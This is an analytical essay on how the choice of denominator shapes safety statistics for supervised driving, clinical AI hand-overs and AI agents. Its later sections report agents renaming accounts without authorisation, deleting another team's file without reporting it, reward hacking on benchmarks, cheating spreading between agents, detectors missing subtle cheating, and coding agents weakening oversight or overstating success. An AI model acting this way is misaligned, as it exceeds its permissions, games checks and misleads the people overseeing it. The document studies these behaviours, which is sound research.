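Tesla's figures are observational. The company says that it couldn't adjust for traffic, weather, time of day or driving complexity, and that readers shouldn't treat the differences as causal. Drivers decide when to use the system, and they may prefer to drive themselves in a snowstorm or through roadworks. To explain the whole 49% difference, the manual miles would have to be about twice as risky as the supervised ones on the same type of road. That would be a large gap, though drivers do tend to take over when driving gets difficult. The cars may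 differ too, because Tesla limited the supervised group to vehicles with its Hardware 4 computer and doesn't describe any such limit for the manual group.

Tesla makes much bigger claims in its advertising. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, the safety researcher Koopman quotes the company's November 2025 claim of "7x fewer major collisions" and argues that Tesla's figures support no useful conclusion. The comparison with the average US driver is certainly weak. Tesla says it estimated the average from federal data on crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed towing, whereas it counts its own crashes by whether airbags or other restraints deployed. The federal data also lacked a suitable split between highways and other roads, so Tesla used the split from its own manually driven cars. Tesla calls the comparison within its own fleet more valid. Koopman's verdict seems right for the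 headline claim but too harsh for the newer comparison by road type.

Suppose the 49% is entirely real. It would mean that a Tesla owner supervising the system has about half as many serious collisions as a Tesla owner driving alone. Whether the system would be safer than those owners with nobody supervising it depends on the catch rate:

0.20 ÷ (1 − c) < 0.39, which requires c < 0.49

If supervising drivers prevent more than about half of the serious collisions the system would otherwise have, the system on its own would be more dangerous than manual driving. Tesla doesn't publish the share its drivers prevent. Waymo's test drivers prevented 59% of contacts, which shows that a share above half is possible, but they were professionals watching a different system, so the figure doesn't establish the share for Tesla's customers.

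The trend over time provides some evidence of whether the system itself has improved. Between 2024 and 2025, the supervised system's serious-collision rate on urban collector roads fell by 43%, and Tesla says that drivers also disengaged it less often. The collision rate without supervision can be no higher than the supervised collision rate plus the intervention rate, so a fall in both lowers that maximum. The system has probably improved on those roads, unless the drivers or conditions changed a great deal. On highways the collision rate rose by 17%, which is small enough to be due to chance.

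### How supervising changes people

A catch rate measured on one group of supervisors may not apply to another group, or to the same group a year later. IIHS warns that monotony and over-trust make drivers less attentive, but it doesn't estimate how many crashes result.

Tesla's data suggest the opposite, and the company takes them as strong evidence against complacency. On North American highways, its in-car monitoring detected 0.44 signs of fatigue per thousand miles when drivers used the supervised system and 1.34 when they drove manually. In Europe, 92% of drivers checked a mirror, window or screen before the system changed lanes to the right, compared with 81% before they changed lanes themselves.

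The lane-change study is weak evidence about ordinary owners because its drivers were operating Tesla's own engineering vehicles. It also looked at moments when something is happening, while the worry is about long stretches when nothing is. The fatigue figures do come from customers, but those customers chose when to use the system, and looking alert isn't the same as being ready to take over. Of the 513 million lane changes the system made in North America, 2.5% came within seven seconds of a warning to the driver. That is a low percentage, as Tesla says, but it amounts to almost 13 million lane changes.

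Even attentive people can take over too late to prevent a collision. Two of the real contacts in Schwall and colleagues' data happened after a trained test driver had taken over, and in both cases the takeover only made the impact milder.

Critics of supervised systems often complain that drivers don't pay attention, and also that drivers are making up for a bad system. Both complaints can be true of different drivers, but for a given crash record, the more crashes drivers prevent, the worse the system must be on its own. If Tesla's customers were asleep and caught nothing, the system's unsupervised rate would be the 0.20 in the table, which would be excellent. Evidence of inattention therefore suggests that the software has needed less help to achieve its record, though it also raises concern about how safe the driver and software will be together in the future.

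### When to compare the pair and when the machine

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) argues that a safety case for Tesla's supervised system has to cover the combination of human and automation, including driver monitoring and interface design. Tesla agrees, saying that judging the system only on how it carries out manoeuvres would mischaracterise it. This is right for a Level 2 product, because the buyer will be supervising the car, and a camera that keeps the driver's eyes on the road prevents crashes just as better steering does.

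A company that wants to remove the supervisor needs to know how often the system would crash without one. Suppose system X would crash 10 times per million miles unsupervised, but its driver monitoring is so good that owners prevent 90% of those crashes. System Y would crash 5 times, and its owners prevent 60%. With supervision, X crashes once per million miles and Y twice, so a buyer should prefer X, but a robotaxi company should prefer Y because Y would crash half as often without a driver.

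Whether a comparison should include human supervisors depends on who will supervise the system in the use being considered. It should include remote assistants if they will still be working after launch, but not a test driver who will be gone by then. The supervisors also have to be of the same kind, so a record from trained test drivers is a poor guide to what ordinary owners will experience. The same test applies to a doctor who can reject a diagnostic tool's advice and to a user who approves a software agent's commands.

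A city can reasonably compare a supervised Level 2 fleet with a driverless one if it only wants to know which, as currently used, hits fewer pedestrians on similar streets. That comparison can't show which company has the better driving software.

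## Clinical AI and the cases handed to a clinician

A test driver watches the whole trip, but a clinician often sees only the cases that a medical AI system passes on. The system may answer simple questions or read clear scans alone and hand over the rest. If the clinician then gets a hard case wrong, the mistake doesn't count against the system, so handing over more cases can improve the system's record.

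A system's *coverage* is the share of cases it handles itself. When coverage is below 100%, there are three error rates to choose from:

- Errors per case handled: the system's errors divided by the cases it dealt with alone.
- Errors per case received: the same errors divided by all the cases sent to it, including those it handed over.
- Errors of the whole service: the system's errors plus the clinicians' errors on the cases handed over, divided by all the cases received.

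Suppose two systems each receive 10,000 similar cases and have the same error rate, 2%, on the cases they handle.

| | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage | 98% | 36% |
| Cases handled | 9,800 | 3,600 |
| The system's own errors | 196 | 72 |
| Errors per case handled | 2% | 2% |
| Errors per case received | 1.96% | 0.72% |
| Whole service, if clinicians err on 1% of cases handed over | 1.98% | 1.36% |
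| Whole service, if clinicians err on 5% of cases handed over | 2.06% | 3.92% |

Per case received, B looks almost three times as safe as A, but only because it did less. For patients, the last two rows matter most, and they give opposite rankings. The general formula is:

service error rate = k × a + (1 − k) × h

Here k is the coverage, a is the system's error rate on the cases it handles, and h is the clinicians' error rate on the cases it hands over. If a and h are the same for both systems, higher coverage makes the service safer only when the system errs less often than the clinicians. In practice h will differ between them, because A hands over only 200 cases, which may be the hardest, while B hands over 6,400, enough to overload a small clinic.

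The equal 2% error rates also don't show that A and B are equally capable, because B probably kept the easiest cases. If A made only 18 of its 196 errors on the 3,600 cases B handled, its error rate on them was 0.5%, a quarter of B's. A fair test would give both systems the same cases and either compare their errors on the ones both handled or adjust the systems until they hand over the same share.

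### An experiment with the hand-over switched on and off

In *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran (2026) tested five language models with and without a hand-over to a clinician. Three were small open models (Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and the medical model Meditron 7B). The others were Google's Gemma 4 E4B and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model responded to 200 synthetic scenarios and another 200 based on hospital records. The synthetic scenarios covered eight kinds of harm, such as missed emergencies and drug errors.

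With every answer, the model had to fill in a "safety card", a form stating what type of advice it was giving, how confident it was and what information was missing. Software then checked the answer and the card against 15 fixed rules, which required, among other things, that:

- the card was complete and correctly formatted;
- the model stayed within its role, for instance by not giving a diagnosis directly to a patient;
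- it didn't recommend treatment while noting that required information was missing;
- it used the right patient's identifier when looking up records;
- it didn't become more specific after the researchers removed information from the scenario.

If an answer broke a rule, the software usually prompted the model to repair it, up to twice, and escalated the case to a clinician if the repairs failed. If the patient identifier was wrong, the software blocked the answer immediately. When the hand-over to clinicians was switched on, users received a fixed message such as "Please consult your healthcare provider" in place of any blocked or escalated answer. When it was off, the researchers scored the answer itself.

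These are the results on the synthetic scenarios for the set-up that Wu and colleagues recommend, in which structured prompts guide the repairs:

| Model | Violations with no checks | Blocked or escalated | Violations with hand-over | Violations without hand-over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 65.0% | 48.5% | 2.5% | 49.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.5% | 35.0% | 1.0% | 35.0% |
| Meditron 7B | 24.0% | 19.0% | 3.5% | 20.5% |
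| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.0% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 6.5% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Wu and colleagues report that no model exceeded 6% when cases could be handed to a clinician, and the highest figure in their main results is 4%. Without the hand-over, rates ranged from 0% to 50% with each model in its best set-up. Qwen reached 82% in a set-up that made no repairs.

Out of every 1,000 cases, Qwen would leave 485 for clinicians and Sonnet 4.5 would leave 15. Yet the five models look about equally safe when judged only by the results with the hand-over.

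With the hand-over on, the violation rate is calculated per case received, so the denominator includes cases that got only a "consult your provider" message. Qwen had 5 violations in 200 scenarios, but the software let through only 103 of its answers. If all 5 violations were in those answers, Qwen's rate per case handled was 4.9%, almost twice the published 2.5%. For Gemma, the two rates are nearly the same.

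Wu and colleagues attribute the gap between models mainly to how often repairs succeed. Fewer than 10% of Qwen's repairs succeeded, because it often produced a card too badly formatted for the software to work with, compared with 82% to 96% for Sonnet and Gemma. Llama doesn't fit this explanation. On the synthetic scenarios, 95% of its repairs succeeded, compared with 44% of Meditron's, yet without the hand-over it had far more violations than Meditron. The software attempted only 22 repairs on Llama's answers and blocked 69 outright. Only a wrong patient identifier triggers an immediate block, so Llama's main problem seems to have been wrong identifiers, which the software never tried to repair.

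### The same zero at 98% and 36% coverage

The coverage figures in the example of Systems A and B come from a larger test in the same study. Wu and colleagues built 2,935 scenarios from 645 patient encounters at three US hospitals and gave them to two versions of Llama 3.1.

| | Llama 70B | Llama 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Violations with hand-over | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Coverage | 98% | about 36% |
| Violations without hand-over | 2.4% | about 65% |

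Both models have no violations with the hand-over on, although the smaller one would leave clinicians with about 32 times as many cases. The same can happen with two versions of one model. On HealthBench Hard, a separate set of 1,000 physician-written scenarios, Llama 8B with the hand-over on had no violations before or after extra training, but its coverage rose from 9.8% to 64.3%.

A rate near zero is also less impressive than it sounds, because the software enforces most of the rules that define a violation before it releases an answer. Some violations are only formatting errors. In another test, extra training raised Llama 8B's violation rate without checks from 13% to 51% on one set of scenarios. Wu and colleagues traced the increase to badly formatted cards and found the model's clinical reasoning intact. After they added 400 formatting examples to the training data, the rate fell to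 5%.

Answers can also satisfy every rule and still be dangerous. One emergency physician reviewed 50 of the 70B model's cases without knowing which answers the software had let through. The violation rate in this test was 0.0%, but the physician rated 5 of the 30 answers that had passed (about 17%) as potentially harmful, including 2 at the most severe level. The errors included a misread lab result, a missed neurological emergency and an unsuitable drug. With one reviewer and 30 answers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 34%.

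In the other 20 cases, the software withheld the answer and showed a message telling the user to consult a provider. The physician saw only this message, and rated none of the 20 cases harmful but all of them as missing critical information. These ratings don't show how many of the withheld answers were dangerous, and so how many hand-overs were necessary is also unknown.

No clinician took over the cases in this experiment. It can measure what the models delivered but not the error rate of a whole service, which depends on what happens to patients after they read the message.

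### A tool that advises on every visit

In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) measured a whole service in which clinicians at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, used a tool called AI Consult. The tool's coverage is zero, because a clinician makes every decision. As the clinician fills in the patient's record, OpenAI's GPT-4o checks it in the background and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians can ignore a yellow signal, but they must open and acknowledge a red one before continuing.

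The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. About half of the clinicians had AI Consult, and independent physicians looked for errors in the visit records. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The tool prevented a diagnostic error in 5.5% of visits, or about one in 18. These figures imply that about 35% of visits had a diagnostic error without the tool and 29% with it.

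These rates, including the 29% error rate, describe the care clinicians gave with or without AI Consult, so they don't show much about how often the tool itself was wrong. Penda's own quality team audited the advice from an earlier version of the tool in 100 random cases and found none that was harmful.

The comparison between the two groups is stronger evidence than either rate alone, because both groups worked in the same clinics and were judged by the same reviewers. But the research team came largely from Penda and OpenAI. The reviewers also judged written records, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller ones, so some of the improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care. The largest reduction, 32%, was in errors in taking the patient's history, which is consistent with this explanation. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling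 better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

A simple model shows why a tool's accuracy and a service's accuracy can differ. Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, writes the error rate of a clinician with an AI adviser as:

team error rate = R × (1 − A) + (1 − R) × (1 − p)

R is how often the clinician follows the advice, A is the AI's accuracy and p is the clinician's own accuracy. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the clinician alone is right 80% of the time, and the clinician follows 70% of the advice, the team errs in 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 13% of cases. The formula has the same form as the one for hand-overs, with R in place of coverage. In this basic version, clinicians follow bad advice as readily as good. If the clinician can tell the two apart, the team's error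 rate will be below 13%, and could be below the AI's 10%. Tajima also estimated R, but from experiments in which laypeople predicted the outcomes of speed dates, so the estimates are a poor guide to how often nurses follow advice.

### An AI that renews prescriptions

Utah is testing a system meant to work with much less supervision. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has used AI to process requests to renew prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* limits the system to drugs that a licensed provider has already prescribed, and excludes controlled substances and any change of treatment. In the first phase, a licensed practitioner must authorise every request.

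According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months and escalated the other 28% to a physician. Applied to 1,000 requests, the published percentages give:

| Outcome | Requests |
| --- | --- |
| AI recommends renewal and the physician agrees | 655 |
| AI recommends renewal and the physician wants more information | 65 |
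| AI escalates and the physician agrees | 193 |
| AI escalates and the physician finds this overly cautious | 87 |

If the AI could act on its own recommendations, its coverage would be 72%. Physicians questioned 9% of the renewals it recommended, which is 6.5% of all requests. Both figures are accurate, so a critic could quote the 9% and the company could quote the 6.5%.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports an even higher agreement rate of 97%. A second physician reviewed the cases in which the first had wanted more information, and the figure counts every case in which at least one of the two approved the renewal. If nobody gives a second opinion on the renewals that the first physician approved, this method can raise the agreement rate but not lower it. A second physician might not have approved some of those 655 renewals.

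All of these figures measure agreement, and physicians can agree with a recommendation that later harms a patient. The State of Utah says that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, so part of the 9% may be ordinary variation between doctors. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, but the state has begun an independent evaluation. After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. A practitioner authorised each request, so that result reflects the AI and the practitioner together.

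Doctronic can also change the coverage. Its co-chief executive, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more renewals. If it stopped escalating all 87 of the requests in the last row, coverage would rise from 72% to about 81%. The error rate per case handled could then rise or fall, depending on how well the AI distinguishes those requests from the 193 that physicians thought it was right to escalate.

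Doctronic also plans to reduce supervision, checking 10% of cases in the second phase and a random sample in the third. Utah approved three more health pilots in October 2026 that could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review, according to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026).

### Why the clinical error rates can't be ranked together

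The experiment and the two field studies produce figures that look comparable until their denominators appear beside them.

| Figure | Event counted | Divided by | Clinician's role | Case mix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% (Wu and colleagues, Llama 70B) | Broken safety rule | Scenarios received | None; a message refers the user to one | Test scenarios from hospital encounters |
| 17% (Wu and colleagues, physician's review) | Potentially harmful answer | Answers that passed the checks | None | The same scenarios |
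| 29% (Korom and colleagues, with AI) | Diagnostic error in the record | Patient visits | Makes every decision | Primary and urgent care |
| 9% (Utah pilot) | Physician wants more information | Renewals the AI recommended | Authorises every request | Renewals of 191 common drugs |

Penda's tool is the only one of the three systems for which researchers showed that care improved compared with similar care without it, yet it would rank last by error rate. Its error rate of 29% is high because the reviewers looked for errors in the whole visit and because clinicians had to diagnose new complaints of every kind, whereas Doctronic's AI starts from a diagnosis and a drug that a doctor has already chosen.

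Standardising for case mix can't make the studies comparable, because they have no kind of case in common. They also count events that differ in kind and not only in severity, such as missing lab results and wrong diagnoses.

The problem persists even within one narrow use of AI. Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026), in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, reviewed 101 studies of AI that writes or drafts reports on medical images. They had planned to combine the results, but couldn't find even two studies that reported the same outcome for compatible tasks in a usable form. Some systems wrote the whole report from the image, while others polished a radiologist's text. Many studies didn't clearly describe the cases where the AI failed to produce a report, which are in effect cases handed to a clinician. If a tool produces nothing for the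 hardest tenth of scans and researchers leave those scans out, its coverage is 90% and its error rate describes only the easier cases.

Comparisons within a single study are more reliable. In one chest X-ray study in the review, AI reports had false-negative findings in 18.5% of 8,580 assessments, compared with 17.8% of the same number for radiologists' reports. Both rates count the same event over the same number of assessments, so the small gap between them is meaningful. To compare two clinical systems in the same way, a hospital could randomly assign incoming patients to one or the other and count the errors in every patient's care, including those handed to a clinician.

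### Reports and recalls without a count of patients

Most medical AI never goes through such a trial, so the remaining evidence on its safety is the reports filed after a product is on sale. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects these in its Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) database. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again.

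In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) matched 823 AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports. Most of the reports concerned a machine that identifies microbes or a blood glucose monitor that people use at home. Babic and colleagues warn against concluding that these products are worse than others, because MAUDE doesn't record how often anyone uses a device, and their makers may just be more diligent about reporting.

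The reports are often incomplete. None of the 943 gave the location of the event, and 73% didn't show whether the person reporting it was a health professional. Two listed a death, but the text of both reports indicated that the device wasn't to blame. MAUDE's categories also suit broken hardware better than typical AI failures. If a tool works well on average but misses disease more often in one group of patients, no single case looks like a malfunction. Missed diagnoses, such as an overlooked tumour, also can't be reported until someone discovers them.

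Recalls are more clearly defined events to count. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that 43 of the 903 AI devices authorised by August 2024, or 4.8%, had been recalled. This figure counts each device once, whether it has read ten scans or ten million. The analysis accounts for how long each device had been on the market but not for how many patients it served, so the 4.8% does not measure a patient's risk. A heavily used device may be more likely to be recalled, since more people have had the chance to notice its faults.

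Of the devices with a published clinical study, 2.6% were recalled, compared with 7.8% of those without one. The gap is much smaller after adjusting for other features of the devices. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, Ren and colleagues estimate a one-year recall risk of 3.7% with a clinical study and 4.9% without one, and the ranges of uncertainty overlap widely. Including hardware seems to matter more. Of the devices that combined software with hardware, 12.1% were recalled, compared with 2.1% of software sold alone.

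Incident reports also appear to miss many of the problems that lead to recalls. For 22 of the 43 recalled devices, Ren and colleagues found no matching report in MAUDE and no matching safety notice from the 18 European countries they searched. A hospital that checked those sources before buying would have found a clean record for about half the devices later recalled.

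## Comparing AI agents in tests and in use

Medical databases seldom record how often people use a device. AI agents usually leave a fuller record, because the software that runs them logs each command and reply. A company could therefore measure its agents' exposure in detail, but it would still have to choose a denominator, such as runs or steps. A single run can contain a thousand steps, most of which may pose no risk to anyone.

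### What counts as an agent, and as exposure

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a *harness*, the software that builds the model's prompts, calls its tools, tracks its progress and schedules checks. The harness can matter as much as the model. In *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 tasks covered by a safety rule that the user had stated much earlier in the conversation. The agent finished the task but broke the rule in 12.4% of runs. When the researchers added software that reminded the model of old rules and checked each action before it took effect, they saw no violations. A safety record labelled "GPT-5.5" could describe either agent.

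An analyst can divide an agent's incidents by at least six quantities:

- runs, meaning complete attempts at a task;
- steps, in each of which the model makes a decision and sees the result;
- tool calls, such as opening a file or sending a message;
- hours;
- changes to outside systems;
- safety-critical opportunities, the moments when the agent could break a particular rule.

One of Wang and colleagues' examples shows how far these units can diverge. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague where to find some code. It renamed a user account without authorisation, sent its question to the wrong person and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for an answer. If the renaming counts as one incident, the rates for this run are:

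| Unit | Amount in the run | Incident rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs | 1 | 1 per run |
| Agent actions | 98 | 1 per 100 actions |
| Hours | 0.37 | 2.7 per hour |
| Changes to outside systems | 2 | 1 per 2 changes |

If the agent had given up instead of waiting, it would have taken 17 actions, and its rate would have been 6 per 100 actions. Waiting made it look almost six times as safe. Repeated failures have the same effect. Wang and colleagues note that such failures can turn a twenty-operation task into eighty operations. If the number of incidents stayed the same, the rate per operation would fall to a quarter.

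Using safety-critical opportunities as the denominator leaves out idle steps, but a clumsy agent can create more such opportunities, as the robots in SafeManip did. The number of assigned tasks is again the better main denominator, although tasks vary enormously in length.

### How small chances add up

Let h be the *hazard*, the chance that an agent commits a violation at a given step if it hasn't already committed one. If h is the same at every step, then over n steps:

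P(at least one violation) = 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

Here (1 − h)ⁿ is the chance of getting through all n steps safely. With a hazard of 0.1%, the results are:

| Steps in the run | Chance of at least one violation |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% |

Two agents with the same incident rate per step can have very different rates per run. If one gets 10-step jobs and the other gets 1,000-step jobs, the second will look more than 60 times as dangerous.

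The formula assumes that every step in every task carries the same hazard, whatever happened earlier in the run. Suppose instead that half the tasks carry no risk and the other half have a hazard of 0.2% per step. The average hazard is still 0.1% per step, but the chance of a violation in a 1,000-step run falls from 63% to 43% because the risk is concentrated in half the runs.

Shen and colleagues prove a weaker result that needs fewer assumptions. If the hazard is at least ε at every safety-critical opportunity, whatever came before, then the chance of a violation within n opportunities is at least 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. The opportunities don't have to be independent, but ε must be the minimum hazard, not the average. In the example with two kinds of task, the minimum is zero, so the formula gives a lower bound of zero.

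An agent will not necessarily break a rule, however long it runs. If the chance of a violation is 1% at the first step and halves at each step after that, the total chance of a violation never exceeds 2%.

Shen and colleagues' experiment shows that the hazard can depend heavily on what came before. They wrote 103 scenarios and ran each five times in four versions. This table gives the share of runs in which the agent completed the task but broke the rule.

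| Conversation | Where the rule appeared | GPT-5.5 | Qwen-3.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short | In the current request | 1.0% | 5.8% |
| Short | Only in earlier messages | 1.0% | 5.8% |
| Long | In the current request | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Long | Only in earlier messages | 12.4% | 9.5% |

A buyer who tested the two models only on short conversations would strongly prefer GPT-5.5. In the last row Qwen-3.6 does slightly better, but the uncertainty is too large to say which model is safer there. The twelvefold rise for GPT-5.5 is much clearer, and neither a long conversation nor an old rule alone produced it.

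### Why results on short and long tasks don't reveal the hazard

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives two reasons why comparing an agent's results on tasks of different lengths can fail as a way to estimate the hazard. Zhao studies task failures in general, but the same mathematics applies to the first violation in a run.

The first problem is that tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent fails at 0.1% of steps in easy tasks and 10% of steps in hard ones, and half the tasks of each length are hard.

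| Share of runs that succeed | 10 steps | 20 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy tasks | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| Hard tasks | 34.9% | 12.2% |
| All tasks | 66.9% | 55.1% |

The agent's hazard never changes within a task, but the last row alone makes the agent seem to become more reliable as it works. In that row, 33% of runs fail in the first ten steps and only 18% of the survivors fail in the next ten, because most of the hard runs have already failed by the eleventh step. Researchers have similarly concluded from real agents' results that the agents become more reliable during a task. Zhao proves that the curves these researchers usually fit, however precisely measured, can't rule out a hazard that rises during a task.

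Running each task twice can show whether difficulty varies between tasks. In the example, a single run of a 10-step task succeeds 66.9% of the time. If all tasks were equally hard, both runs would succeed 0.669², or 44.8%, of the time. The actual figure is 55.1%, which is higher because difficulty varies. It also matches the success rate for a single 20-step run, as expected if the hazard is constant within each task, because two runs of 10 steps contain as many chances to fail as one run of 20.

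Repeated runs don't solve the second problem, which is that all these calculations assume the first 10 steps of a 20-step task are as hard as a 10-step task. Zhao tested this assumption with chains of simple arithmetic, in which each answer feeds into the next calculation and software can check every step. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, attempted 100 problems eight times each in a 24-step version and a 48-step version. The first 24 steps were the same in both versions.

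| | 24-step version | 48-step version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs with the first 24 steps all correct | 697 of 800 | 573 of 800 |
| Average failure rate per step over those steps | 0.57% | 1.38% |

A model failed more than twice as often per step on the same calculations when more steps followed. Longer lists of numbers in the prompt seem to explain most of the difference. In another experiment, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b completed the first 48 steps correctly 31.5 percentage points less often when the task had 96 steps. Final results alone would not show this effect, because a 48-step run that fails at step 20 has the same final result as one that fails at step 40.

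Zhao tested only two models on arithmetic, without the tools that agents use, so the effect may differ in size for agents. But the experiments show that the assumption can fail badly. Evaluators can address this with little effort by giving agents short and long tasks that begin the same way, and recording whether each run has had no violations by a fixed step.

Even with a full log, it can be hard to tell at which step a run went wrong. Wang and colleagues had an AI model trace the errors in 95 failed runs. The typical error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the typical gap before it became visible was 67% of the run's length. In 37 of 88 runs, the model placed the error's origin earlier than the step that human annotators had marked as decisive.

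### Gray Swan's fixed scenarios

Giving every agent the same tasks mostly removes the problem of unequal tasks. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched a public set of such tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. One of its benchmarks measures *reward hacking*, which means cheating to satisfy a task's checks without doing the job as intended. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of these scenarios, in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and filed no report.

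| Model | Developer | Cheating rate | Rate ratio against GPT-6.2 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% | about 5 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% | 10 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% | about 80 |

These figures are much easier to compare than the robotaxi or hospital records. Every model faced the same scenarios, so no developer could improve its result by choosing easier work, and one organisation decided what counted as cheating. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data, but this makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the scenarios are fair. According to Faisal, the company pays for its public tests itself under a conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

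The smaller gaps need more caution than the large ones. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with an uncertainty interval that Faisal gives as 1.2% to 7.8%. Sampling error of that size could greatly affect a comparison with GPT-6.2 Astra, but it couldn't account for the whole gap with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Averaging over 25 scenarios gives each one a weight of 4%, so the published rates are already standardised to the same mix. A buyer's work is unlikely to have that mix. Suppose model X cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the others, while model Y cheats in 1% of runs in every scenario. X averages 0.8% and Y averages 1%. If that one scenario makes up half of a company's work, X's rate for the company is 10% and Y's is still 1%. Gray Swan publishes its results by environment, so a buyer can at least recalculate the averages with different weights.

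### What the test conditions leave out

The instructions a company writes can also change the rate. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. Cheating fell from 33.0% with the ordinary instructions to 8.5% with the strictest ones. But four models cheated more when given instructions against cheating, so a ranking of models under one set of instructions may not hold under another.

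An agent's permissions determine what it can damage. An agent that can only read files can't delete another team's work, however often it tries. Two companies could buy the same model, give it different access and end up with different incident records. Supervision also differs. The cheating rate doesn't account for a person who reads proposed commands and rejects the bad ones, so it is closer to an unsupervised rate than to what a careful user would experience.

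The presence of other agents can make an even larger difference. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and more than 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A rate measured on solitary agents could therefore be far too low for a team. Agents in a network also don't behave independently, so 256 agents in one network provide less evidence than 256 separate runs.

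A cheating rate also measures only one kind of harm. Another of Gray Swan's benchmarks tests resistance to *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Google's newest models were among the strongest on that test, according to Faisal, although they cheated more than the best OpenAI and Anthropic models. Someone deploying an agent to read email from strangers might care more about prompt injection than about cheating.

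### Cheating that nobody detects

Every measured cheating rate also depends on the detector. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, uses an AI monitor to find cheating in its evaluations. The institute tested the monitor against examples that people had identified, but still treats its results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. NIST, the US standards agency, describes its cheating figures as detections by its current tool, not as an "absolute claim about the behavior of any model".

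If a detector missed the same share of every model's cheating, the ratios between the models' reported cheating rates would still be right. Suppose two models each cheat in 8% of runs, but the second does it more subtly. A detector that finds 90% of the first model's cheating and 45% of the second's would report rates of 7.2% and 3.6%, so the second model would appear to cheat half as often.

Unequal detection could explain Gray Swan's results only if the detector were much better at catching some models' cheating than others'. For GPT-6.2 Astra to cheat as often as Gemini 3.8 Flash, the detector would have to miss almost 99% of Astra's cheating while catching all of Flash's, which is very hard to believe. To explain the gap between Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, the detector would have to be five times as likely to catch Fable's cheating as Astra's, which is less implausible but still a large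 assumption.

A better approach is to plant shortcuts in the tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one, as Efroni (2026) did with a set of coding tasks in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*. This method removes the need for a person or an AI judge to interpret the log, but it can't show how often agents find shortcuts that nobody planted.

The choice of denominator can also make cheating look more or less common. In Kouremetis's test with ordinary instructions, models passed 41.5% of tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Passes that involved cheating therefore made up 15.4% of all attempts and 37.1% of passes. The share of passes is relevant to whether a pass can be trusted, while the share of attempts is closer to Gray Swan's measure, which divides by runs.

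### Counting incidents in real use

Records of real use include the users' own tasks, permissions and instructions, but they lack the equal conditions of a test. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined about 8,600 coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce. Some came from the public dataset SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own staff. AI judges looked for cases where agents weakened monitoring or review without the user's permission, or overstated how complete or reliable their work was.

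| Severe cases | SWE-chat sessions | Transluce sessions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weakening oversight | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |
| Overstating success | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

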